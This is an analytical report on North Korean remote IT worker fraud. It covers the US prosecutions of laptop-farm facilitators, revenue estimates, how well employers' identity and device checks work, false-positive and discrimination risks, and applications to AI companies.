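The focus on facilitators is also a deliberate policy. According to the Justice Department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted*, the department's National Security Division and the FBI launched the "DPRK RevGen: Domestic Enabler Initiative" in March 2024 ("RevGen" is short for revenue generation). The initiative prioritizes finding and closing American laptop farms and prosecuting the people who host them. A senior FBI counterintelligence official quoted by the IRS argued that even North Korea can't succeed in this scheme without willing US citizens.

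Some of the cases began before the initiative. Agents searched Matthew Knoot's home in Nashville in August 2023 and Christina Chapman's in Arizona two months later.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Most of the facilitators pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Wire fraud is a scheme to get money or property by lying about something important, using an electronic communication that crosses a state or national border. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to defraud someone. For a conspiracy, they must show that he knowingly joined an agreement to commit the fraud. He need not have told the lies himself, so a laptop host who never spoke to an employer can be guilty.

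In May 2025, the US Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States*, a case about painting contracts, that someone who lies to get a contract can be guilty of wire fraud even if he didn't mean the other side to lose money. This largely rules out one possible defence, that the employers got the work they paid for.

Aggravated identity theft means knowingly using a real person's details, without lawful authority, while committing another serious crime such as wire fraud. The defendant must have known that the details belonged to a real person, so using a wholly invented identity doesn't qualify. A conviction normally adds two years to the sentence for the other crime. Chapman pleaded guilty to it, as did Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold identities.

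To prove money laundering, prosecutors usually have to show that the money came from a crime, that the defendant knew it did, and that he moved it to hide its origin or keep the crime going. Passing wages through a shell company is a typical example.

The main sanctions law in these cases is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A criminal conviction under it requires a wilful violation, meaning the defendant knew his conduct was illegal. For a facilitator, prosecutors would probably have to show that he knew he was dealing with North Korea, and many facilitators deny this. In the January 2025 indictment of Erick Prince and four others, prosecutors brought the sanctions charge against only the two North Koreans. All five faced charges of conspiracy to commit fraud, launder money, transfer false identity documents and damage protected computers.

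Shortly before Chapman's sentencing, Fortune (2025) reported that she had told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved. This was no defence to the fraud charge, which depends on deceiving the employers, regardless of who benefits. But lack of knowledge can't be the only reason sanctions charges are rare. Kejia Wang, who managed the New Jersey network, knew he had met a North Korean about the scheme, and his guilty plea doesn't include a sanctions offence either. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, the same as a sanctions offence, so prosecutors may have seen little to gain from a charge that is harder to prove.

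As a result, a conviction for wire fraud doesn't necessarily prove that the worker was North Korean. In a Georgia case, the US attorney herself referred to "likely North Korean overseas technology workers".

### The main cases

The table uses figures from the Justice Department, the IRS and news reports. "Unproven" means the defendants have not been convicted. The Georgia company count is an official total of 136 companies minus those in the two other cases that the total covers.

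| Defendants | Role | Period | Companies | Money for the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Laptop host in Arizona | Until October 2023 | 309 in the US | $17.1 million | 102 months in prison |
| Matthew Knoot | Laptop host in Nashville | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | 18 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Identity broker in Kyiv | 2021 to May 2024 | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 60 months |
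| Erick Prince | Supplied workers and hosted laptops | June 2020 to August 2024 | At least 64 in the whole scheme | Over $943,000 | 18 months |
| Emanuel Ashtor, Pedro Alonso de los Reyes, Jin Sung-il, Pak Jin-Song | Alleged partners of Prince | April 2018 to August 2024 | Same scheme | Same scheme | Unproven |
| Kejia Wang | US manager of the New Jersey network | 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 108 months |
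| Zhenxing Wang | Laptop host in the network | Same scheme | Same scheme | Same scheme | 92 months |
| Eight others indicted with Zhenxing Wang | Alleged members of the network | Same scheme | Same scheme | Same scheme | Unproven; at large |
| Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar, Audricus Phagnasay | Lent identities and hosted laptops | September 2019 to November 2022 | About 32 | $1.28 million | 12 months for Travis; probation for the others |
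| Michael Bostelle, Juan Pena Carrillo and 12 others | Alleged laptop hosts and their partners | 2019 to July 2025 | Over 70 | About $3 million | Unproven |
| John Kurrle | Lent his identity and security clearance | June to October 2025 | 9 job offers | At least $4,800 | Pleaded guilty; awaiting sentence |

Chapman's case is the largest by revenue. The employers included a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a car maker. The workers saved job advertisements from companies they wanted to join, and also tried, mostly without success, to get jobs at two government agencies. Chapman sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad. The workers used 68 stolen identities at the 309 American companies, so they used each one at four or five companies on average. Prosecutors asked for nine years, and in July 2025 the judge sentenced her to eight and a half.

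Knoot's laptop farm was much smaller, but the employers spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, twice what they had paid in wages. After the search of his home, Knoot lied to investigators and destroyed evidence. He was sentenced almost three years later, on 1 May 2026. Besides the prison term, he must pay the companies $15,100 and forfeit the $15,100 he had earned.

Didenko ran a website, Upworksell.com, where foreign IT workers could buy or rent identities to get jobs on freelance platforms. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*, he managed up to 871 identities and paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to host computers. The department seized the site in May 2024 and redirected its visitors to the FBI. Polish police arrested Didenko that month, and Poland extradited him at the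 end of the year.

It isn't clear how much of Didenko's business came from North Koreans. When he pleaded guilty, the Justice Department described his customers as overseas IT workers "including North Korean IT workers", so some of the 40 companies may have hired people from elsewhere. He agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, more than prosecutors say his customers earned at those companies.

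Prince, through his company Taggcar, helped at least three North Koreans get jobs. He and Ashtor were arrested in the United States and Alonso in the Netherlands. When Prince was sentenced in May 2026, Ashtor was awaiting trial, Alonso had spent about 16 months in the Netherlands waiting for a decision on his extradition, and Jin and Pak were fugitives.

The three men in the Georgia case let the workers use their names. Travis, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, while Salazar received $4,500 and Phagnasay $3,450. CyberScoop reports that Salazar and Phagnasay each got three years' probation and a $2,000 fine.

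Their forfeiture orders were much harsher. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* lists them as $193,265 for Travis, $409,876 for Salazar and $681,926 for Phagnasay. They total almost exactly the $1.28 million that the companies paid in salaries, so each man apparently owes everything earned in his name. Phagnasay has to forfeit nearly 200 times what he kept, whereas Prince owes only the $89,000 he received.

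Kejia Wang received the longest sentence in the table. His scheme brought in less than a third as much as Chapman's, but he ran its American side. He and Zhenxing Wang must forfeit a total of $600,000, of which the government had collected $400,000 by their sentencing in April 2026, according to the Justice Department. At the same time, the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about the eight other defendants and a suspected IT worker.

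Investigators recovered little of the money that had already gone through the network. The 29 bank accounts they seized held only tens of thousands of dollars.

### The searches and the Ohio indictment

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and seized about 200 computers. Eight of the searches took place in October 2024 as part of the New Jersey investigation. The other 21, between 10 and 17 June, produced about 137 laptops, an average of six or seven per address, which fits the trend towards smaller farms.

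The FBI searched the Texas homes between 21 and 25 September 2026. About 100 of the 187 devices came from North Texas. On 13 October the Justice Department (2026) announced the results and an indictment in Ohio as parts of one coordinated effort. Greig asked the department whether the Ohio arrests were connected with the Texas searches, but it didn't respond.

In the Ohio case, prosecutors accuse Bostelle, from Pennsylvania, and Pena Carrillo, from Texas, of wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. They have also charged ten people in China and two others whose names are still secret. The alleged victims include health care, communications and manufacturing companies. According to Greig, prosecutors allege that the two Americans hosted laptops and helped workers use false documents to get jobs and verify bank accounts. The department didn't explain why the man accused of running the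 scheme's shell company faces no charges.

The most recent guilty plea came on 28 October 2026 from Kurrle, the defence contractor's employee in Virginia. Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026) reports that he faces up to 20 years in prison and will be sentenced on 28 January.

### Revenue per company

Dividing the official revenue by the number of companies gives a rough estimate of the scheme's earnings per employer. The figures below are rounded. The November 2025 row covers the guilty pleas of Didenko, Prince and the three men in Georgia, which the department announced together.

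| Case | Revenue | Companies | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | $17 million | 300 | $57,000 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | $5 million | 100 | $50,000 |
| Ohio indictment (unproven) | $3 million | 70 | $43,000 |
| November 2025 pleas | $2.2 million | 136 | $16,000 |

The November average is probably too low. Prince's scheme earned at least $943,069 and the Georgia scheme about $1.28 million, which together account for the $2.2 million total. The department therefore seems to have counted Didenko's 40 companies but not the money they paid. Without those companies, the average rises to about $23,000.

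Of the two remaining schemes, the Georgia scheme earned about $40,000 per company, close to the Ohio average, and Prince's earned about $15,000.

Even within Prince's scheme, the average doesn't describe a typical job. Ten of the 64 companies paid at least $866,255, an average of nearly $87,000 each. If the later total of $943,069 covers all 64, the other 54 paid an average of only about $1,400 each. Some of those jobs may have ended within days or been small freelance projects. Or prosecutors may have traced the payments from only some of the companies.

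The other averages may cover similar differences between companies. In the New Jersey network, one software firm paid a single worker about $199,000, four times the average. A company that hired three workers still counts only once. Most of the official totals, for both money and companies, are minimums, so the true averages could be higher or lower.

An average also leaves out what employers spent on checks and repairs, which in Knoot's case came to twice the wages.

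Adding up the company counts would overstate the number of victims. Prince's 64 companies appear in the January 2025 announcement, among the 136 in November, and again among the "nearly 70" that the Justice Department gave for Prince and Knoot in May 2026. Different networks may also have placed workers at the same company. Chapman's scheme and the New Jersey network both got into Fortune 500 companies, but prosecutors haven't published lists that would show how many, if any, were the same.

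### What the cases establish

The convictions are good evidence that facilitators in the United States helped foreign workers deceive hundreds of employers for years, but weaker evidence about the workers themselves. Most of the defendants pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the full evidence against them, and a facilitator may know little about the workers he helped.

The six North Koreans named in the Prince case and in the separate cryptocurrency case were all at large when the department last reported on them. Didenko and Alonso were arrested in European countries that cooperate with American prosecutors. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Russia or North Korea, so the people who run the teams are fairly safe from arrest as long as they stay there.

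The cases also suggest that many employers don't discover the fraud themselves. Agents found more than 90 laptops in Chapman's home, and the head of the FBI's Dallas office said that each laptop from the Texas searches potentially represents a company that had hired a North Korean, according to the Justice Department. Some of these companies may already have dismissed the worker and been waiting to get the laptop back. But many probably still thought they had an ordinary employee until the FBI told them otherwise. The government hasn't published how many found out this way.

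The four cases in the revenue table and Knoot's come to about $28 million over several years, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of the scheme's income for 2024 alone ($350 million). Either most of the scheme has never reached an American court, or the estimates are too high, or both.

### Whether prosecution deters anyone

Officials present the sentences as a warning to other Americans. By May 2026, the Justice Department had counted eight sentences for US-based laptop hosts in five months. The work pays badly for the risk. Knoot, for example, had to give up his earnings, which came to about $840 for each month of his prison sentence.

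Enforcement also makes the scheme less profitable for North Korea. A seized laptop may end a job immediately, and smaller farms mean more people to pay. The facilitators' share of the revenue ranged from about 1 percent in Chapman's case to about 14 percent in the New Jersey network. If smaller farms push that share towards 14 percent, North Korea will keep noticeably less of each salary.

The Justice Department acknowledges that the workers respond to arrests by finding new helpers. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the disruption from the Texas searches to be short-lived. In May 2026, CyberScoop reported that countermeasures were growing but that the scheme was still widespread and affected an unknown number of businesses.

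The direct financial damage from the searches is probably small. Suppose each of the 187 devices from Texas was used for a separate job that would have brought in another $43,000, the Ohio average. The searches would then have cost North Korea about $8 million, or 1 to 2 percent of its estimated income for 2024. The real loss is probably lower, since some devices were not laptops and some jobs would have ended soon anyway.

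Publicity about the prosecutions did not stop Kurrle's partners, who were still applying for jobs in his name in October 2025, nearly three months after Chapman's sentence made national news. Kurrle says he didn't know that North Korea was involved. A prison sentence can't easily deter someone in that position, although news of the cases might make him suspicious.

The scheme can also move abroad. American police can't simply search the home of a freelancer in South Asia or West Africa who does a team's work or interviews. Prosecutions give the workers another reason to continue this move, but they can't be the only reason, because Mandiant had seen the workers spread to European employers in 2024.

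The Treasury can sanction people abroad without arresting them. According to Greig, the Treasury says one of the two Russians it sanctioned in October 2026 had laundered at least $3.5 million in cryptocurrency since January 2025. That is more than the Ohio scheme allegedly earned in over six years, so stopping one such launderer might matter more than closing many laptop farms. However, sanctions do little to someone who has no money in the United States and can use banks or exchanges that ignore them.

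The prosecutions have probably made the scheme more expensive to run without making it much smaller. It is too early to be confident, because most of the sentences came after November 2025 and were for work that ended by the end of 2024. No one has published a count of the workers' active jobs before and after the searches, which would be the best test.

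## How employers try to detect false applicants, and how well it works

Prosecutions have removed few North Korean IT workers from their jobs, so employers depend mainly on their own checks, which start with the CV and can continue for as long as the job lasts. Most published figures on how well these checks work come from companies that sell them. The figures also count only the impostors somebody noticed, so they don't show what share a check misses.

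### Which warning signs point to a false identity

The joint alert that IC3 published on 31 July 2026 lists nine warning signs for online job platforms and six for people who hire. According to the alert, an applicant who shows several of them may be a North Korean IT worker. Some signs are much weaker evidence than others because many honest remote workers show them too. The table pairs twelve of the signs with their most obvious innocent explanations.

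| Warning sign | Honest people it also fits |
|---|---|
| Several accounts share one identity document | Almost nobody |
| The identity document looks forged or edited | Almost nobody, apart from someone who tidied up a bad scan |
| The face on video doesn't match the photo ID | People with an old photograph |
| Different people seem to use the account at different times of day | Freelancers who share work with a partner |
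| The payment account is in another name | People who have changed their name or use a company account |
| Several accounts use one internet address | Housemates and people in shared offices |
| One account uses several internet addresses within a short time | Travellers and VPN users |
| The applicant refuses to appear on video | People with a poor connection or no privacy at home |
| The profile contains unnatural phrases | Anyone working in a second language |
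| The applicant offers to work for less than the market rate | Beginners and people in cheaper countries |
| The account stays logged in for a very long time | People who never log out |
| The applicant wants cryptocurrency | Freelancers in countries with unreliable banks |

An edited document or a face that doesn't match gives employers reason to doubt an applicant's identity, but charging low rates or keeping the camera off only shows how someone works. According to the alert, language models can hide unnatural phrasing.

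Proof of a false identity doesn't show that an applicant is North Korean. Axios' *Fake IT worker schemes expand beyond North Korea* (2024) reports that HYPR, an identity company, detected a fake IT worker from another country. But an American employer rarely has to establish nationality before acting. According to Welling and colleagues, suspected identity fraud is generally a lawful reason to suspend or dismiss someone.

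### Application patterns

Employers can compare applications with one another before speaking to any applicant. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, advises companies to search their databases for repeated patterns in CVs, email addresses, phone numbers and education. In Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*, he says Amazon uses an AI model to look for connections to nearly 200 institutions the company considers high-risk, irregularities across applications, and locations that don't fit together. Staff then check what the model finds.

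The workers can make these patterns harder to see by spreading their applications widely. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reports that Recorded Future linked one group, with 22 personas, to applications at more than 1,100 companies. Most of those companies would have had few repeats to find. Schmidt says the workers also impersonate real software engineers and use stolen passwords to take over dormant LinkedIn accounts.

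Amazon has published the best-known count of suspected North Korean job applications. IT Pro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* (2025) reports that the company rejected that number between April 2024 and December 2025. HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025) adds that the total includes attempts to get in through contractors. DiMolfetta's *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (2026) reports that the count had roughly doubled a year later, to nearly 3,900, and that applicants were using AI to make false work histories harder to spot.

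The new total implies about 2,100 attempts in the latest year, so the monthly rate nearly doubled. But Schmidt had said that attempts were rising by an average of 27 percent each quarter during 2025, and at that pace the total would have passed 5,000 by now. Either the workers' attempts grew more slowly in 2026, or Amazon now detects a smaller share of them. A count of detected attempts is not enough to determine which. Amazon has less to gain from a high number than a firm that sells screening, though blocking many false applicants makes its security team look good.

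The most alarming claim comes from Endorsed, a San Francisco startup that sells applicant screening. *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Endorsed found patterns associated with the scheme in 11 percent of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States in the third quarter of 2024, 44 percent a year later and an estimated 47 percent in the most recent quarter.

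This doesn't mean that half of the applicants are North Korean, because the figure counts applications, and a small number of people could send a large share of them. The 22 operatives that Nisos studied sent almost 167,000 in about nine months. The flagged applications are also only suspicious, and Endorsed passes them to its customers for human review.

The traits that flagged applicants share are another reason for doubt. More than a quarter claimed to live in Texas, many listed Amazon, Google or Meta as past employers, and their most common first names included Sai, Michael, David and Kevin. Endorsed says the impostors copy ordinary applicants for camouflage. Alternatively, the software may be flagging many ordinary applicants, including Indians, among whom Sai is a common name. Only an independent check of the applicants' identities could show how often that happens. Endorsed's chief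 executive says that even several such traits should never make someone suspicious without other evidence.

An even looser estimate comes from Harrison Leggio, a cryptocurrency founder, who told Fortune (2025) that about 95 percent of the CVs he received came from North Koreans pretending to be American. This is only his impression, and the workers are known to favor his industry.

### Documents, faces and references

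Employers can check whether an identity document looks genuine, whether its numbers are valid and whether its photograph matches the applicant. Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that some of the workers' documents are genuine, which means they pass any test of the document itself.

The security firm Huntress investigated five suspected workers in 2026, according to its August report that year, *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*. One of them, hired for what seemed to be a sales or marketing job, had used documents whose identification numbers were all valid, so an employer that checked only the numbers would have found nothing wrong. The numbers belonged to a real person whose police photograph was online after an arrest, and the face in that photograph was different from the one on the documents. The signatures also appeared to have been added digitally.

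In an Australian case, Huntress had documents from two supposedly Chinese employees of a healthcare company. Their passports had issue dates one day apart and were photographed eight minutes apart with the same model of phone. Both employees seem to have submitted a picture of the back of the same identity card. Their electricity bills, supposedly from China's state power company, contained nonsense words such as "dlutter" and links to an Arizona utility's website.

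Anyone who read the bills carefully could have noticed the nonsense words. Investigators found the other overlaps only because they could compare two sets of documents, which an employer that had hired just one of the pair couldn't have done.

Face verification compares a live image of the applicant with the photograph on the document, so an altered photograph defeats it. In its July 2025 guidance, the FBI therefore suggests comparing the photograph and contact details with social media profiles, portfolio websites and payment platforms. This helps if the real person has pictures online, but not if the worker created those profiles too, because the employer is then comparing one part of the persona with another.

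The FBI tells employers to contact past employers and universities directly, and Skadden warns them not to use contact details supplied by the candidate. This avoids fake referees but doesn't detect a career history copied from a real person. The cell Nisos studied usually combined a real person's data with new email and LinkedIn accounts, so a past employer that still has the real person's old address or phone number could ask them whether they applied for the job. Many companies would refuse for privacy reasons, and no one seems to have measured how often this method works.

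### Interviews and meetings

A video interview tests whether a candidate knows his subject and his own supposed past. Socure, an identity verification company, interviewed a man called Anthony, who it believes was North Korean (Fortune, 2025). He was friendly and fluent for 20 minutes, then lost track when the questions had two parts and needed more explanation. Many honest people also struggle with such questions, so his difficulty may have been most useful as a reason to investigate him further.

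Employers also ask what Welling and colleagues call "soft" questions about the applicant's claimed town and past jobs, because the answers are difficult to script. Nisos, for example, asked its applicant about a hurricane it had invented. Leggio uses a cruder test, asking applicants to insult Kim Jong Un before he will go on with an interview (Fortune, 2025). A North Korean under surveillance might well refuse, but an Iranian accomplice, an American facilitator or a chatbot user who had prepared for the question would have no reason to.

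*North Korea IT fraud cell flooded US firms with 167,000 bids* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the cell Nisos infiltrated took part in more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 offers, or one offer for about every 285 interviews. Employers clearly rejected these candidates often, but the figures are hard to interpret. Several interviews may have been for the same job, and an interviewer who rejects a weak developer hasn't necessarily noticed that he is using a false identity.

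The FBI also advises employers to save images of the candidate and compare them with the person who appears in later meetings, because whoever passes the interview may not do the job. This takes little effort and catches a different person taking over the meetings, but not a team that has the same person attend every meeting while someone else writes the code.

Skadden recommends meeting applicants in person at least once before employing them, using software that detects AI-generated video, or both. Meeting in person prevents applicants from altering their video, but the workers can pay a stand-in to attend, as they do for drug tests and fingerprinting. Flare found documents showing that workers had reached fingerprinting and the final stages of hiring at major telecommunications and defence companies. The prospect of fingerprinting hadn't made these workers withdraw, though they may not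 have passed.

### The laptop, the network and the payroll

After sending a laptop, an employer can check where it is and what is connected to it. Welling and colleagues suggest delivering the laptop only to a verified address where the recipient must show photo identification, or having the new employee collect it from a colleague. Skadden adds that the employee should confirm the serial number during set-up, to prove he has the laptop, and log in with a physical security key where possible.

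A facilitator can defeat both of Skadden's measures by reading out the number and plugging in the key. Some keys need a touch at each login, though, so the facilitator would have to be at home and paying attention. Address checks may also be losing value, because DTEX's *Identifying North Korean IT Workers* reports that the workers now rely less on traditional laptop farms.

In another of the Huntress cases, a laptop seems to have moved after it was successfully delivered. A contractor that managed a financial company's IT set up the laptop on 24 July 2026, and it had probably reached the new employee by 27 July. Early on 31 July somebody connected it to a travel router, which suggests it was being moved again. It joined a home network about twelve and a half hours later and was connected to a KVM device about four hours after that. It then switched to a wired connection and never went back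 to wireless, perhaps because it was now in a laptop farm. The company wouldn't have known about the move if it had checked only the delivery address.

Huntress learned about this worker after another security firm had warned the employer. It then searched its other customers' machines for the same kind of KVM device and for a video capture card it had also found. That search led it to the sales employee with the altered documents, who had started 13 days earlier. He was the only one of the five whom nobody had already suspected. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that device records can confirm suspicions than that they usually raise them. Huntress sells this kind of monitoring. The search also depends on devices appearing under their real names, and CrowdStrike has seen workers disguise a capture card as a webcam.

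Network monitoring checks where logins come from. Silent Push's *Unmasking the DPRK Remote Worker Problem* argues that blocking logins from unexpected countries stops many simple attempts, but not those that go through a laptop farm. Login locations still expose careless workers. In the case Deeba describes, the worker normally logged in from China, so an attempted login from an unknown device in Missouri triggered the alarm.

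That worker used Astrill VPN, as did the three suspects at the Australian healthcare company. The researchers in Deeba's account call it a reliable indicator of North Korean activity, while Huntress warns that VPNs in general often produce false alarms. Working hours are also ambiguous evidence. The three Australian accounts were busiest at midnight UTC, which is 9 am in Pyongyang, but Huntress notes that this is also within working hours in Australia and China. Less than half of the accounts' activity took place during the hours the employer expected, which was harder to explain innocently.

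Amazon caught a worker in a contractor's job by measuring delays in his typing. According to IT Pro, the delay was more than 110 milliseconds, compared with the few milliseconds normal for an employee in the United States. This suggested that he was typing from another country. Such evidence is useful because a stolen identity doesn't reduce the delay, though a bad connection might also cause one.

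Payroll checks begin when the worker needs to be paid. The FBI advises employers to compare all employees' bank details, which can expose several workers who share an account. Skadden also recommends checking new bank details against the identity documents and auditing the payroll for "phantom" workers. An account in the stolen name would match the documents, and the audit wouldn't flag someone who delivers code every week. None of these sources reports how many impostors payroll checks have caught.

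### Checking again after hiring

Schmidt advises verifying identity at several stages of hiring, and employers can continue these checks after hiring by using the saved images the FBI recommends. Repeated checks are most useful when they compare the person doing the job with the person who applied. An employer that only re-examines the same forged licence will probably reach the same conclusion.

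Welling and colleagues warn that a dismissed worker knows the company's systems, teams and hiring process, and that he or his associates may apply again with a new persona designed to fit one of its vacancies. They suggest watching for delivery addresses, bank details and portfolio material from the earlier case, and looking especially closely at applications for the job he just left.

The FBI tells employers not to give new hires access to any systems until their background checks are complete. This won't help if a stolen identity produces a clean report, so it also matters what new accounts can access. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) describes Material Security's study of the companies it monitors. In one month, suspected North Korean workers reached onboarding at four of them. At one, about 277,000 files containing Social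 Security numbers were open to every employee or to anyone with a link. Another had an even larger number of source code files but shared almost none of its files beyond their owners.

Material's figures for a whole year give the best available picture of how far suspected workers get:

| Stage | Suspected personas | Share of those that made contact |
|---|---|---|
| Made contact | 2,429 | 100% |
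| Reached an interview or later | 1,100 | 45% |
| Reached onboarding | 27 | 1.1% |

Most of the personas that did not reach onboarding may have lost out to better candidates or taken other jobs, so the last row does not show that employers detected almost 99 percent of them. "Onboarding" here includes offer letters and background checks, so some of the 27 may never have received a login. The table also leaves out any personas that Material failed to recognise, which were probably the most likely to be hired. Material sells security products, so it benefits if employers worry about what a false employee could access.

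In the same study, Material found 41 percent of the personas at more than one organisation, and one persona at 19. Of the 27 personas that reached onboarding, 18 were pursuing jobs elsewhere at the same time. A single employer can't see this overlap. If employers could share what they knew, a false applicant caught by one might be much easier for the next to recognise, but a mistake about an honest person would also spread.

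### What a check that catches 90 percent would do

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and 200 of them are impostors. A check catches 90 percent of impostors and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest applicants. It flags 180 impostors and 196 honest people, and misses 20 impostors. A little over half of the people it flags are honest, even though the check sounds accurate.

The numbers are only an illustration, since none of the companies above has published both error rates for its method. The result depends heavily on how common impostors are:

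| Impostors among 10,000 people | Impostors flagged | Honest people flagged | Impostors missed | Share of flagged people who are impostors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,700 | 4,230 | 106 | 470 | 98% |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 20 | 48% |
| 20 | 18 | about 200 | 2 | 8% |

The top row is calculated as if Endorsed's 47 percent were a share of people, in which case an employer could trust nearly every flag. The bottom row is probably closer to the position of a company that searches its existing staff, because most impostors never get hired. Such a company has to look for a sign that is very rare among honest employees, such as the combination of a KVM device and a disguised camera that Huntress looked for. Flagging everyone who uses a VPN would produce far more false alarms than impostors.

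### Why several checks can fail together

If two checks each miss 10 percent of impostors, it seems that using both should leave only 1 percent, or 2 of the 200. That is right only if the impostors who pass one check are no better than the rest at passing the other. The general rule is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

In the example, 20 impostors pass the first check. If the second check misses a tenth of them, 2 get through, and if it misses half, 10 do. If they all have something that defeats both checks, all 20 get through.

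When an applicant uses a stolen identity, the background check, the numbers on the document and the past employer can all describe the same real person. E-Verify, the US government's online system for confirming that a new employee may work, compares the details with official records, which also describe that person. Another search of records would therefore have done little to stop someone like KnowBe4's hire, even though each result looks like new support for the applicant.

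Skadden cites Unit 42's view that no single control is enough and employers should combine several. The combination works best if the checks can't all fail for the same reason. Neither a device log nor a phone call to the real person with the name on the contract, using a number the applicant didn't supply, relies on the applicant's claim to that name. Even these checks can fail together when a facilitator lends his own name, home and face, because he is the real person and will confirm everything.

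False alarms can cluster too, because one innocent circumstance can trigger several checks. A recent immigrant in a shared flat may have unusual phrasing, a short credit history, a VPN for calling home and a poor video connection. These share a cause, so they aren't four separate pieces of evidence against him. In the example, an employer who rejected only people flagged by two checks would reject 162 impostors and about 4 honest people, but only if the checks were unrelated.

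### Discrimination against Asian and immigrant applicants

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes a magazine article about an employer named Wijckmans who became suspicious during interviews. One applicant, who said he was in the United States, had an Anglo name and appeared to be a young Asian man with a strong foreign accent. He had a virtual background, a bad connection and a strong interest in the salary. Wijckmans then saw a chat window reflected in the applicant's glasses, with messages scrolling past. The reflection was evidence of what the applicant was doing, whereas his name, face and accent would fit many Asian Americans.

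A check can have a low overall error rate and still make most of its errors on one group. Suppose that 1,960 of the 9,800 honest applicants in the example are Asian. If the check wrongly flags 6 percent of them and 1 percent of the other honest applicants, it still flags 196 honest people, the same 2 percent as before. Of those 196, 118 are Asian, and an honest Asian applicant is six times as likely to be flagged as other honest applicants are.

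Automated screening can repeat such an error at many companies. NextShark's *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* describes research on a general hiring tool, not a fraud check. The researchers calculated that if applicants had each applied for ten jobs, 4 percent would have been rejected for all ten, more than they would expect if each employer had decided independently. A shared fraud score could likewise lead many employers to reject someone whose identity a North Korean worker has stolen.

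American law limits how employers can screen applicants. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment decisions based on race or national origin. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Recruiting and Hiring Workers*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles national-origin complaints against employers with 15 or more employees, and a section of the department's Civil Rights Division handles those against employers with 4 to 14. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, employers also can't restrict a job to citizens unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* lists refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents among those the citizenship rule protects.

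The rules are strictest for Form I-9, which every American employer uses to confirm that a new employee is allowed to work. The employer can't ask for particular documents, or for more of them, because of someone's citizenship status or national origin. Welling and colleagues say employers should accept documents that look valid and refer suspected fraud to specialists. But a good forgery also looks valid, so an employer that wants stronger proof of identity has to get it from a separate check that it applies to everyone in similar jobs.

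Some sensible security advice conflicts with these aims. Huntress suggests checking recently issued documents more closely, which makes sense after the Australian case, but new immigrants often have new documents. A missing Social Security number is also a poor sign of fraud, since the U.S. Department of Justice says new arrivals may start work while they wait for one. Huntress also suggests requiring notarised documents, which is safer if the employer asks every new hire for them, outside the I-9 process.

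Companies that fear sanctions may reject any applicant who seems suspicious. In June 2026 Skadden reported that neither the Justice Department nor the Treasury's sanctions office had taken action against a company for hiring one of these workers by mistake, although both could. A rejected applicant, however, may have a discrimination claim straight away.

An employer can treat candidates equally without weakening its checks by asking everyone who applies for a remote developer's job to appear on camera, answer a few unscripted questions about past work and collect the laptop in person. Welling and colleagues advise recording the objective reason for each further step, such as a mismatched document or an unauthorised remote-access program, and training recruiters in both the warning signs and what the law forbids. A flagged candidate should get another check and a chance to explain, since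 196 honest people would be flagged in the example. If the employer also records how each review ends, it can find out whether the people it wrongly suspects are mostly Asian or immigrant.

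## Attempts to get hired at AI companies, directly and through contractors

North Korean IT workers have been getting more interviews at AI companies since mid-2023, according to Conant and Tilley's study for Okta. They call the increase marked but don't quantify it in the text. They counted both "pure" AI companies and businesses that add AI to existing products, so a maker of accounting software with a new chatbot might be included.

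Most companies in such a broad group have no valuable model to steal. A start-up that sells an AI legal assistant, for example, may send each question to a model on another company's computers. The start-up has its own code, its customers' documents and an access key, which works like a password for the model. A thief with the key could run up a large bill but couldn't download the model's weights. Other start-ups use models whose weights are already public. Frontier AI developers and the cloud companies that run their models have the secret weights worth copying. Okta doesn't say how many of the interviews, if any, were with frontier developers, so the increase doesn't show that the workers have come closer to those weights.

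### Why the interviews increased

Okta thinks the workers are probably applying opportunistically to a growing number of AI jobs rather than moving effort away from other industries to pursue AI. Their interviews for AI specialist jobs seem to have risen in proportion to demand for AI specialists, and their interviews overall drop during Western holidays, when companies hire less. Both patterns suggest that the workers follow the job market.

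North Korean IT workers respond to vacancies quickly. In Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025), Sam Rubin of Unit 42 says that within 12 hours of a large company posting a new job, more than 90 percent of the applicants were suspected North Korean workers.

A proper test of this explanation would compare AI companies' share of the workers' interviews with their share of remote developer vacancies. If both shares rose from 2 to 6 percent, for example, the vacancies alone could explain the increase in interviews. If the interview share rose to 15 percent instead, there would have to be another cause as well. Okta says the rise "appears proportional" but doesn't publish the comparison.

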